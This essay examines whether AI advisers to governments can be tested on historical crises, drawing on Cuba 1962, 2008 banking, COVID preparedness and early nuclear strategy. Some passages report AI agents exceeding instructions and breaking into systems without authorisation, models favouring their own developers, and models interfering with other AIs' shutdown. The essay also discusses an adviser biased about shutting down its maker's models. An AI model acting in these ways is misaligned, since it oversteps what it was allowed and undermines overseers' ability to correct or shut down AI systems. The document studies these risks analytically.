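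The events of September 2026 were closer to the Lehman weekend. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that early in the month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

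No state threatened another over this, and OpenAI could end the pause when it chose. But the episode suggests that a president's AI adviser would need to predict whether a company will stop and whether its competitors will follow, and to know what the government can offer or threaten. A test on bank rescues covers more of this than a test on missile crises.

In a crisis over advanced AI, a private company could control what nuclear powers are fighting over, which has rarely happened in past crises. The Suez crisis of 1956 comes close, since it began when Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal. Testers could score an adviser separately on bank rescues and nuclear standoffs, but the combined scores would probably miss how private control and nuclear rivalry interact. For example, a government might promise a rival that an AI project will stop, but the company might refuse or move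 the work abroad.

### Capabilities that change, and systems that act

The missile sites in Cuba became more dangerous during the crisis, but analysts could follow the construction. In 2008, falling prices weakened banks day by day. An AI project could change much more during a crisis than the missile sites or the banks did. If AI systems made research ten times faster, as in a scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues consider, a one-month crisis would contain ten months of progress at the old rate. The balance of power at the end might be very different from the balance at the start. Whether a leader should delay would depend on whose systems were improving faster, which perhaps neither side would know.

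AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running code by themselves, could also take part in a crisis. Beaumont reports that OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions and got into government websites without authorisation. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that an outside testing company had misconfigured the test, leaving the model with internet access.

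People exceed their instructions too. Soviet officers shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba on 27 October 1962 without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy had to judge what the attack meant. So an adviser tested on the 1962 crisis gets some practice with unauthorised acts.

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network during a standoff, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the US government ordered the intrusion, the company did, or nobody did. A claim that the software acted by itself may be true more often than a claim that an officer disobeyed orders, but it is also a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack. Past crises provide little evidence of how often leaders would believe such a claim.

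A crisis of this kind may already have happened. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the technology industry has neglected a real flare-up between the two nuclear powers while worrying about imaginary disasters. If AI did nearly start a war, the incident belongs in a backtest because it would be more informative about AI-shaped crises than another Cold War case.

### Rivals with similar advisers

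Before 2008, many banks, investors and rating agencies relied on similar assumptions about mortgages, so when those assumptions failed, they were all wrong at once. Kennedy and Khrushchev also misjudged each other, but their advisers had different training, information and ideologies.

Rival governments might soon consult the same AI model, or models from different companies trained on much the same text. Suppose each side's adviser misreads a type of signal 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both misread it together only 4 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both misread it 20 percent of the time. Testing an adviser on past crises can measure how often it errs, but how often both sides err together also depends on the other side's adviser.

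If both sides in a crisis rely on similar AI advisers, the advisers may make the same mistake, which could turn a misunderstanding into a war. For example, a satellite might fail during a crisis between two states that have reason to suspect each other. If one adviser suspects an attack and the other suspects an accident, the calmer side may have time to explain. If both suspect an attack, each may advise its leader to strike first. Similar advisers could also help, because each might predict the other's advice more accurately. Which effect is larger depends on which mistakes the advisers share.

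There is some evidence that models from different companies tend to make similar choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models from ten providers choose tasks that they then had to perform, and found that their preferences were similar. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. For consumer products, each of the five picked GPT-4's description between 77 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges.

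A shared preference for certain product descriptions is weak evidence of shared errors about an opponent's intentions. Neither study measured strategic mistakes, so it is unknown how often rival advisers would make the same ones. In a historical test, the opponents are also people who had never consulted anything like the adviser. Advice that works against them might fail when the other side's adviser is recommending the same move.

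### An adviser with a stake in the answer

Leaders have long had advisers with interests of their own. Military chiefs may favour plans that use their forces, and Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary in 2008, had previously run the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Leaders can allow for such interests when they know about them.

In a crisis involving advanced AI, an AI adviser might have to give advice that affects its own future. After a serious loss of control over AI, for example, a president might ask whether to shut down every model made by the adviser's developer. No crisis before advanced AI involved a question like that. An adviser could therefore score very well on past military and financial crises, and be fair in its advice about them, but still be biased about whether to shut down those models.

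The most relevant study concerns companies' reputations. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models graded how favourable each answer was to the company. The analysis adjusted for how favourable each model generally was and how bad each story was.

Models from four companies favoured their own maker more than this would predict. On a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (complete partiality), the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Among the models tested from each of the four companies, the newest was the least partial. This could be real progress, but Finke and Casper note that newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

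Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI in general by asking 11 of them for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups. About 75 percent of the lists of five recommendations included something related to AI, usually in first place. That isn't necessarily bias, since AI may often be a good choice and nobody knows how often it should appear.

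Their test on salaries is more convincing. It used pairs of closely matched jobs, one related to AI and one not. Changing only the job title, from the ordinary one to the AI-related one, raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 percent. Actual pay for the matched jobs differed by under 3 percent.

Results about AI-written text are mixed. The models in Laurito's experiment preferred text by AI models, but Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than about four percentage points. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that labels can reverse the preference. Models chose AI-written passages about 50 percent of the time without labels, 40 percent when the passages were correctly labelled as AI-written, and 63 percent when they were wrongly labelled as human-written. Models may favor the style of AI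 writing but discount text labelled as AI-written.

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In 2024, eight models expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. But when they were shown ten predictions from each and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm, often even when it had made more errors. Newer models, tested in January 2026, mostly bet on the better predictor, and the trust they expressed slightly favoured algorithms. A bias that a government measures in one version of an adviser may therefore disappear or reverse in the next.

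Models have also acted to protect other AI systems without being asked. Every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* did so, sometimes by interfering with the other system's shutdown.

These studies provide little evidence about strategic advice. None of them asked a model to advise a government on shutting down or restricting AI, and the measured effects are often small. It is also unclear which way an adviser would be biased, since training that makes a model wary of AI risks could make it too ready to recommend a shutdown. But even a small bias can tip a close decision, and if every copy of the adviser shares it, asking a second copy won't correct it.

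### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

How much this matters depends partly on whether AI is enough like nuclear weapons for Cold War experience to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known case that it is. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would frighten its rivals because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

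*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which a state that tries to dominate others through advanced AI can expect rivals to sabotage its AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. It also borrows Cold War methods for keeping the situation stable, such as making the steps of escalation clear in advance.

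Critics doubt that sabotage would deter in the same way. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, rejects the parallel with mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, calling it especially worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems imminent. But it predicts that sabotage would slow AI progress without stopping it for good. It also warns that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

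In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, so the practical task is to make that temptation less dangerous.

Both sides seem partly right. States probably would consider sabotage if they thought a rival was about to gain permanent dominance, and the critics don't rule that out. But the comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak on a crucial point. A nuclear attack is usually unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, when a state can only estimate what the rival's software can do. If the estimate is wrong, the state either attacks a harmless project or acts too late.

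The Cuban missile crisis is a better match for this kind of AI crisis than the nuclear standoff that followed it. Kennedy was trying to stop a rival from completing a deployment, and his advisers argued about whether to strike before the missiles were ready. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme are closer still. A government worried about such an AI crisis would learn more from backtests on these cases than from tests on nuclear deterrence. However, the targets in these cases were physical equipment, which is harder to copy and move than software.

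### What stays the same

States still have armies, borders and the power to regulate companies. In September 2026, while industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, the White House was preparing to host AI executives. Leaders still bargain without knowing what the other side can do or how much it will risk. In the CSIS games, AI added to players' uncertainty, but they still saw the rival's leaders as the people they had to persuade and looked for ways to send them clear messages through diplomats.

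Domestic politics would also still matter in an AI crisis. In September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a rescue plan for the banks, then passed a revised version four days later as markets fell. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, American lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, after the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An adviser that ignored Congress would have given poor advice in 2008 and would probably give poor advice in an AI crisis.

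People within organisations will still disagree. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes when Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade, and OpenAI held back its new model because its own researchers raised concerns. Fear will also still cause errors. Slovic and Lin expect AI to amplify leaders' existing blind spots.

An adviser that understood Washington's fear during the Cuban missile crisis might correctly predict that a government unable to see inside a rival's data centre will assume the worst. To recommend a response, it would also need facts specific to the crisis, as it would have in 1962. It would need to know how soon the rival's system will be finished, whether the company running it would obey an order to stop, and whether a copy exists elsewhere.

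## Did success or preparation in one crisis carry over to the next?

American banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again in the crisis ten years later. No AI adviser has a record across two real crises, so the nearest evidence comes from institutions and people that have one, and the banks are the best-measured of these.

The 1998 crisis began when Russia defaulted on its debt that August. Investors who lost money there sold other assets to raise cash, which pushed down prices around the world, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44 percent of its capital in a month. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury Secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked whether a bank's losses in 1998 predicted its losses in 2007–08. Banks might have learned from the first crisis,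 so that those hit hardest did better in the second. They might have kept the business practices that had exposed them. Or every crisis might be unique, so that losses in one wouldn't predict losses in the next. Lehman Brothers' chief executive claimed in March 2008 that his bank had "learned a ton" in 1998, but it filed for bankruptcy six months later.

The study covers 347 American banks that existed both in July 1998 and at the end of 2006. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors compared how far each bank's share price fell from 3 August 1998 to its lowest point that year with its return from July 2007 to December 2008. For every percentage point that a bank's shares lost in the first crisis, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year in the second. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse than average had roughly a 12.5 percent chance of failing by the end of 2009, compared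 with 7.5 percent for the average bank. The link remained after adjustment for size, borrowing and other traits.

Nearly all of the 1998 result's predictive power came from the worst performers. Banks in the bottom fifth in 1998 had returns about 23 percentage points a year lower in 2007–08 than banks in the top fifth, while the three groups in between did not differ significantly from the top one. Even so, only about 44 percent of the banks in the worst third in 1998 (51 banks) were in the worst third again in 2007–08, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Among the smaller half of the banks, with assets below about $2 billion, the 1998 result had no predictive power.

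### What the weak banks had in common

About 43 percent of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, but past losses predicted later ones no better at those banks than at the others. This suggests that the repeated losses were not due to the same reckless people staying in charge. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors conclude that the weakness lay in lasting business models. The table compares how the 51 banks that did badly in both crises and the remaining banks funded themselves just before each crisis, as a percentage of liabilities.

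| Source of funds | Weak banks, 1997 | Other banks, 1997 | Weak banks, 2006 | Other banks, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing | 27 | 9 | 18 | 8.5 |
| Customer deposits | 59 | 84 | 65 | 79 |

Short-term lenders can refuse to renew their loans in a panic, while most depositors have government insurance and less reason to withdraw their money. The weak banks also had about 30 percent more leverage (assets relative to shareholders' equity) and had grown faster in the three years before each crisis.

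These traits explain only part of the result. Controlling for short-term funding did not weaken the link between a bank's 1998 losses and its later losses, and controlling for growth weakened it by about a quarter. Something else about these banks persisted that nobody has identified. This is a point in favour of track records, because the 1998 losses were a sign of a weakness that the banks' accounts did not fully reveal.

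The link held only between the two crises. Banks' returns over a similar period in 1997, when markets were calmer, did not predict their losses in 2007–08, and their losses in 1998 did not predict their returns in the good years of 2005 and 2006. If advisers are like banks in this respect, a record of sound advice on routine policy would be a poor substitute for a test on past crises.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues caution that some banks may have learned from 1998 and still suffered in the next crisis. These banks may have responded by buying assets that looked safer, such as highly rated mortgage securities, which then collapsed. The sample also leaves out banks that disappeared between the two crises, which may have included some of the weakest.

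### Could countries have seen 2008 coming?

Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hurt some countries more than others. They collected data on over sixty possible causes for 107 countries, all from 2006 or earlier, including house prices, financial regulation, foreign reserves and trade imbalances. They measured the damage by 2008 changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. Most of the commonly cited causes had no clear link to the damage. An early-warning system would have a harder task because it would also have to predict when a crisis will come.

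Other economists had more success, and Rose and Spiegel describe their work in a later column for VoxEU. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos found that several warning signs, especially a country's foreign reserves, helped explain how hard the crisis hit it. Olivier Blanchard and colleagues found that developing countries with more short-term foreign debt grew less. Other researchers pointed to rapid credit growth or fixed exchange rates.

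Rose and Spiegel reply that many such findings change with the choice of countries or the measure of damage. Credit had grown quickly in Australia, Canada and South Africa, which came through fairly well, while house prices had fallen in Germany and Japan, which fared worse. They accept that a few warning signs hold up. Countries suffered more if they had loose credit regulation, a lot of short-term foreign debt, or a large current-account deficit, which roughly means they were spending more abroad than they earned there.

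They then tested the model that best fitted 2008 on the global downturns of 1991 and 2001. Loose credit regulation, the most reliable warning sign for 2008, had often accompanied less damage in the earlier downturns. This is an example of concept shift in real data. An adviser that had learned from 1991 and 2001 to count loose credit regulation as a strength would have been wrong about 2008.

The negative results have limits too. The 2009 model did not account for the spread of trouble from one country to another, and 107 countries is a small sample for testing sixty causes. But most of the positive results came from searching data on the 2008 crisis for its causes, which is a much easier test than predicting it with a warning sign from an earlier crisis. Foreign reserves are a partial exception, since economists were already using them in the 1990s to predict currency crises.

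The 1998 crisis was a useful guide for banks, while the 1991 and 2001 downturns were poor guides for countries. One likely reason is that 1998 and 2007–08 hurt banks in much the same way, as assets that had seemed safe lost value and lenders withdrew. The three global downturns had less in common, even though all are classed as "global recessions". The one in 1991 followed the Gulf War and German reunification, and the one in 2001 followed a collapse in technology shares.

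### How the Great Depression guided policy in 2008

The people managing the 2008 crisis had the Great Depression in mind as a precedent, and some of them knew it very well. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had made his academic name studying it. In the standard account, the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for letting banks fail and the money supply collapse in the early 1930s.

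The precedent helped in some ways. Eichengreen, in *Hall of Mirrors*, a history of the two crises, argues that fear of another Depression led policymakers to strengthen troubled banks quickly and keep the money supply and prices from collapsing. Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, a commentary on the book, describes governments as adopting Friedman's ready-made remedy, with real but very incomplete results.

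The precedent also led officials to focus on the wrong part of the financial system. By 2008 a great deal of lending came from shadow banks, firms such as investment banks and money-market funds that do much of what banks do without taking ordinary deposits. Many of them borrowed from investors for days or weeks at a time, and in 2008 it was mainly these investors who rushed to withdraw their money, rather than bank depositors as in the 1930s. In an interview with Good Authority, Eichengreen says officials concentrated on stabilising the banks and did too little about the markets for short-term borrowing until very late. He thinks Friedman and Schwartz's focus on bank failures contributed to this neglect.

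The old remedy of keeping the money supply and prices stable was also too weak by itself, though Friedman and Schwartz had left the impression that it would be enough to prevent the worst. Once interest rates had fallen to zero, the Federal Reserve's usual tool became much less effective. According to Eichengreen, governments then also had to spend more and support particular institutions and markets.

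How much the experience of the Depression helped in 2008 therefore depended on how people stated its lesson. "Rescue the banks" was too narrow. The broader lesson that panic is most dangerous for anyone who borrows for days and lends for years would have applied to both crises. Officials could not have used it to identify the firms in danger, but it would have given them a reason to look beyond the banks. The table above suggests that asking who borrowed and lent this way would also have been useful in 1998.

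This is one historian's judgement about one crisis, made with hindsight, and nobody can rerun 2008 with officials who had never studied the Depression. Eichengreen also points out that by preventing a complete collapse, governments made deeper reform harder, because the financial system kept more of its reputation than it had in the 1930s and opponents of reform were able to regroup. He expects the next crisis on this scale to come much sooner than eighty years after the last.

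### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020 many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's Statement* called this belief "dangerously mistaken" and concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had long planned for influenza. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain lacked one of the first defences against a new disease, a system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

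The Inquiry's other findings make this a less clear case of preparation failing to transfer than it appears. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and had never been properly tested. In 2020 the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. Hospitals and social care were already close to capacity, and responsibility for emergencies was spread across a complicated set of organisations, so a severe influenza pandemic might also have gone badly. Britain's reputation for readiness rested largely on plans, which makes it weaker evidence about transfer than a record of handling real outbreaks would have been.

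The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wide range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst-case" one, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and have teams from outside government challenge official plans. These remedies apply fairly directly to backtests. A government that tested its AI adviser mainly on the Cuban missile crisis would repeat the mistake of planning for one disease.

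### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The Global Health Security Index provides a more systematic test. It first appeared in 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, and scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, then had one of the highest death tolls in the world. Early studies found the same problem across countries. In 2020 Aitken and colleagues reported that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "but in the opposite direction", meaning that countries with higher scores had fared worse.

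Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths. They also tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for the old. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. To correct for under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. To correct for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died there if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A result of 2 would mean twice as many deaths as American rates would produce.

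Before the age correction, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After it, the correlation was a moderate −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. The link remained when the researchers adjusted for national income.

However, the link disappeared when excess deaths were estimated with figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Two of the paper's authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also written the 2021 edition of the index, so they had some stake in the result.

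The parts of the index that best predicted deaths had little to do with pandemics specifically. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths. The correlations for practising response plans (−0.12) and emergency operations (−0.03) were not statistically significant. The United States had the highest overall score, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 41st on deaths and 30th for "risk environment", a category that covers government, inequality and public trust.

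The correlation between index scores and age-adjusted excess deaths also depended on geography. It was −0.53 among 145 countries and territories that are not islands, but −0.17 among 49 islands, which is again indistinguishable from zero. Many islands had low scores but kept the virus out by closing their borders. The index gave higher scores to countries that had *not* restricted trade and travel in earlier outbreaks, so it penalised a measure that worked for islands.

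*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, found less support for the index. It covered 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was no longer significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects broader structural capacity, such as wealth and strong institutions. Early detection was the only specifically medical category that still mattered in their analysis.

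This does not quite refute the 2023 result. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, and scores vary less within each group, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. The sample also leans towards richer countries. Still, the two papers agree that general capacity mattered a lot.

Backtest scores could have the same limitation. They might separate capable AI models from weak ones, because capable models do better at almost everything. But they might be of little help in choosing between two leading models, which is the choice a government is more likely to face.

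### What experience of SARS was worth

SARS, a disease caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) examined whether places SARS had reached behaved differently in 2020. In late January, when most countries had no COVID-19 cases, people in places that had seen SARS cases searched Google for "SARS" twice as much as people elsewhere. Where SARS had killed people, they searched five times as much.

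Governments in those places were also quicker to close schools and workplaces and to restrict travel as domestic cases rose. The pattern held outside Asia, so being close to China does not fully explain it.

It is less certain whether this saved lives. The 2020 paper reported that, from 11 March, cases per head were 59 percent higher and death rates 25 percent higher in countries without SARS deaths. The abstract of the journal version (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021) includes the findings about attention and speed, but none about cases or deaths. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found fewer infections and deaths in 2020 in countries that had had more SARS cases, after adjusting for about twenty other factors. However, it used officially reported deaths, which misled early studies of the preparedness index. Only about ten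 places outside mainland China had SARS deaths, and they may have shared other advantages.

South Korea shows how experience could help. It had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. *Learning from the past*, a survey of spine surgeons, notes that the country had since adopted policies for approving new tests rapidly. When COVID-19 arrived, it could begin mass testing early. But exposure to earlier epidemics did not guarantee a good response. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19* notes that the United States had also dealt with SARS and MERS but did poorly in the first months.

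Canada is a more telling case because people had died of SARS there and an official commission had drawn the lessons. Its central recommendation was the precautionary principle, that governments should act to reduce a risk without waiting for scientific certainty. In a 2020 report for the Canadian Federation of Nurses Unions, Mario Possamai, a former senior adviser to the commission, found that Canada had not followed this principle during the COVID-19 pandemic. While experts debated whether the virus travelled through the air, some health workers could not get the respirators that filter out airborne particles. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, where hospitals routinely used them with COVID-19 patients, the number of infected health workers was still in single digits at the end of July 2020.

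The unions that published the report were in dispute with the government over this equipment. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, replied to it that many of the early successes had come from lessons learned from SARS, CJME reported. Leading Canadian experts in pandemic planning disagree about how much the country learned, according to Policy Options. But at least on respirators, Canada had the right lesson in writing and did not act on it.

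### Why some records carried over

Past performance was most informative when the second crisis strained the same thing as the first, as it did for banks that depended on nervous lenders and for health systems facing a second SARS-like virus. It was much less informative for economies in three different recessions. A shared label such as "pandemic" or "recession" was not enough to make performance in one crisis a good guide to performance in the next.

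Even when two crises were very similar, strength in the first did not guarantee strength in the second. A bank that kept borrowing short-term stayed fragile by default, but a country that had learned from SARS had to maintain supplies, laws and trained people for seventeen years and then use them. This may be why failure in 1998 predicted more than success did.

The banks kept their habits for almost a decade, even when their chief executives changed, but a developer can retrain or replace an AI adviser within months. A government would need to repeat the backtest for every version, or it could be relying on the record of an adviser it no longer uses.

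Leaders also have to recognise which past crisis they are repeating. This was unusually easy with COVID-19. On 30 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about a patient who had tested positive for a SARS-like coronavirus, so the relevant precedent was known before most countries had a case. In 2008 officials also had a precedent, but they realised late that the panic had moved outside the banks. No laboratory test will show whether a confrontation over AI is more like the missile crisis or the fall of Lehman Brothers, so an adviser could know the right lesson from each and still apply the wrong one.

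## How did strategists cope when nuclear weapons had no precedent?

The officials who handled the crises of 2008 and 2020 could look back on earlier panics and epidemics. After August 1945, military planners had to prepare for a war between nuclear powers, and no such war had ever happened. They had years of recent experience of other wars, but nobody could be sure how much of it still applied.

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old Yale professor who specialised in naval strategy, was among the first to work through the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* reports that he dropped sea power within days of Hiroshima and started a book on the bomb. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the main purpose of armed forces, which until then had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them.

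### What Brodie kept and what he dropped

Brodie thought the atomic bomb mattered mainly because it destroyed so quickly. Ordinary bombs could also flatten a city, but only in a long campaign that gave the victim time to mobilise. A country that shot down nine out of ten planes carrying atomic bombs would still lose its cities.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, concluded that it was a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. If the victim could strike back, even an attacker certain of victory would suffer more destruction than any defeated country ever had. Retaliation did not have to be certain, since an attacker who believed there was a good chance of it would be deterred. The first task was therefore to build a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. Brodie wanted it spread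 over many remote sites, underground where possible, under a commander who could act even if Washington had been destroyed.

He then went through the military ideas of the previous war.

| Idea | Brodie's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expand a small peacetime army once war starts | Dropped for atomic war | The cities and their factories could be gone within days |
| Seek safety in having more bombs than the enemy | Mostly dropped | The weaker side could still destroy the stronger side's cities |
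| Rely on sea power to decide the war | Mostly dropped | Sea power works slowly, and the war might be short |
| Invade and occupy to finish a war | Kept | Heavy bombing had not put Germany's rocket sites out of use for good |
| Use the navy to stop invasions | Kept | Ships carry far more than planes, so a large invasion still needs the sea |
| Keep a fleet that is hard to find | Kept, for a new purpose | It could hide a force for retaliation |

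In each case Brodie asked what had made the old idea work and whether the bomb had changed that. He treated comparisons the same way. Some observers hoped that countries would leave atomic bombs unused, as they had mostly left poison gas unused in the Second World War. Brodie replied that this was a single case, and that armies had given up little by forgoing gas, because ordinary bombs worked at least as well and soldiers had masks. Ordinary bombs were no substitute for the atomic bomb, and soldiers had no comparable protection against it.

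Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) grants that Brodie made some wrong predictions but judges that nobody foresaw the nuclear future better. But the ideas he dropped soon mattered again. In 1950 the United States entered a long war in Korea, which it fought without atomic bombs, using reserves it called up and supplies it shipped across the Pacific. Brodie had allowed for such a war, in which he said a fleet would keep all its old functions, but a reader who remembered only his main conclusion would have been badly prepared for it.

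### Officers and analysts

Brodie warned that officers might have to dismiss as irrelevant "experience gained the hard way in the recent war". The War Department's *Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* argued instead that the tactics of earlier wars would still be used and that the country would still need armies, navies and air forces. But Brodie and the War Department both wanted to disperse military stockpiles and put them underground.

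In the 1950s civilians took over much of the work on nuclear strategy. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. They used economics and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One question they studied, associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, was how two countries that both wanted peace could still end up at war.

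Suppose that peace does a country no harm, being struck first does it 100 units of harm, and striking first does it 50 because its attack destroys many of the enemy's weapons. If the enemy is about to strike with probability p, the expected harm from waiting is 100p. A leader who only compares expected harm will attack once p rises above 50 percent. Each side knows that the other reasons like this, which makes both more nervous. If both hide their weapons so well that striking first leads to 95 units of harm, attacking makes sense only when p is above 95 percent. The calculation supports Brodie's case for a force that can survive an attack, but the numbers are invented, and nobody had data from a nuclear war to replace them.

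The civilians gained real power in 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense and brought in the economist Alain Enthoven. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, Enthoven recalled that officers had previously set military requirements while a separate official managed the budget. His office was told to examine both, and it soon questioned the belief that Soviet forces in Europe were far larger. The Soviet army supposedly had 175 divisions from about two million men, while the American army had 16 from one million. Since this meant about 11,000 soldiers for each Soviet division and 62,000 for each American one, the number of divisions was a poor measure of strength. When the analysts counted soldiers instead, they found the two alliances about equal in central Europe.

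In a popular story, a general doubted Enthoven's qualifications, and Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The story circulates in more than one wording and has no firm source from the time, so it is safest to treat it as an anecdote. Enthoven's argument is fair, but it also applies to him, because his data didn't cover nuclear war any more than the general's experience did. His office's work was most reliable when it dealt with soldiers and tanks, which could be counted.

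Enthoven argues in *Military Vs. Civilian* that experience eventually settled one dispute between Air Force leaders and civilian analysts. In the 1950s, the leaders thought that all wars would be nuclear, so they built the F-105 mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. The analysts cancelled it in favour of the F-4, which he says proved the better fighter for non-nuclear war. Enthoven was defending his own decision. If he is right, the experienced officers had adapted so completely to nuclear weapons that they discounted non-nuclear war, which the civilians still thought possible.

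His office also developed "controlled response", a doctrine for fighting a nuclear war in a deliberate way instead of firing everything at once. It could work only if the enemy also showed restraint, and nobody had experience of mutual restraint in a nuclear war.

### How long did testing take?

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Jervis described three waves of research on deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting (summarised in Lonergan, 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). Brodie's generation wrote the first wave just after the Second World War. In the second, during the 1950s and 1960s, strategists used simple game theory to develop nuclear strategy. Researchers did not systematically compare the theory with real crises until the third wave, mainly in the 1970s.

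*Deterrence Theory Revisited* (Jervis, 1979) lists the main third-wave studies. The earliest is a 1963 article by Bruce Russett, published seventeen years after Brodie's essay, and most of the others appeared between 1968 and 1978. Until then, strategists relied on ideas that the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* describes as "based largely on deductive reasoning".

Earlier writers had stressed commitment, meaning that a state must be seen to keep its promises and carry out its threats. The theory changed when third-wave researchers found evidence that commitment mattered less than the theory implied, and that how much each side cared about the issue itself mattered more. Jervis adds that the theory barely covered rewards, ways to change an opponent's motives, or the limits of where it applied.

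By 1979 American leaders had already acted on the untested idea that every dispute affects a country's reputation everywhere. A government that believes this will fight hard over places that matter little to it. Jervis thinks this explains a large part of American policy in Vietnam.

### Munich in Korea and Vietnam

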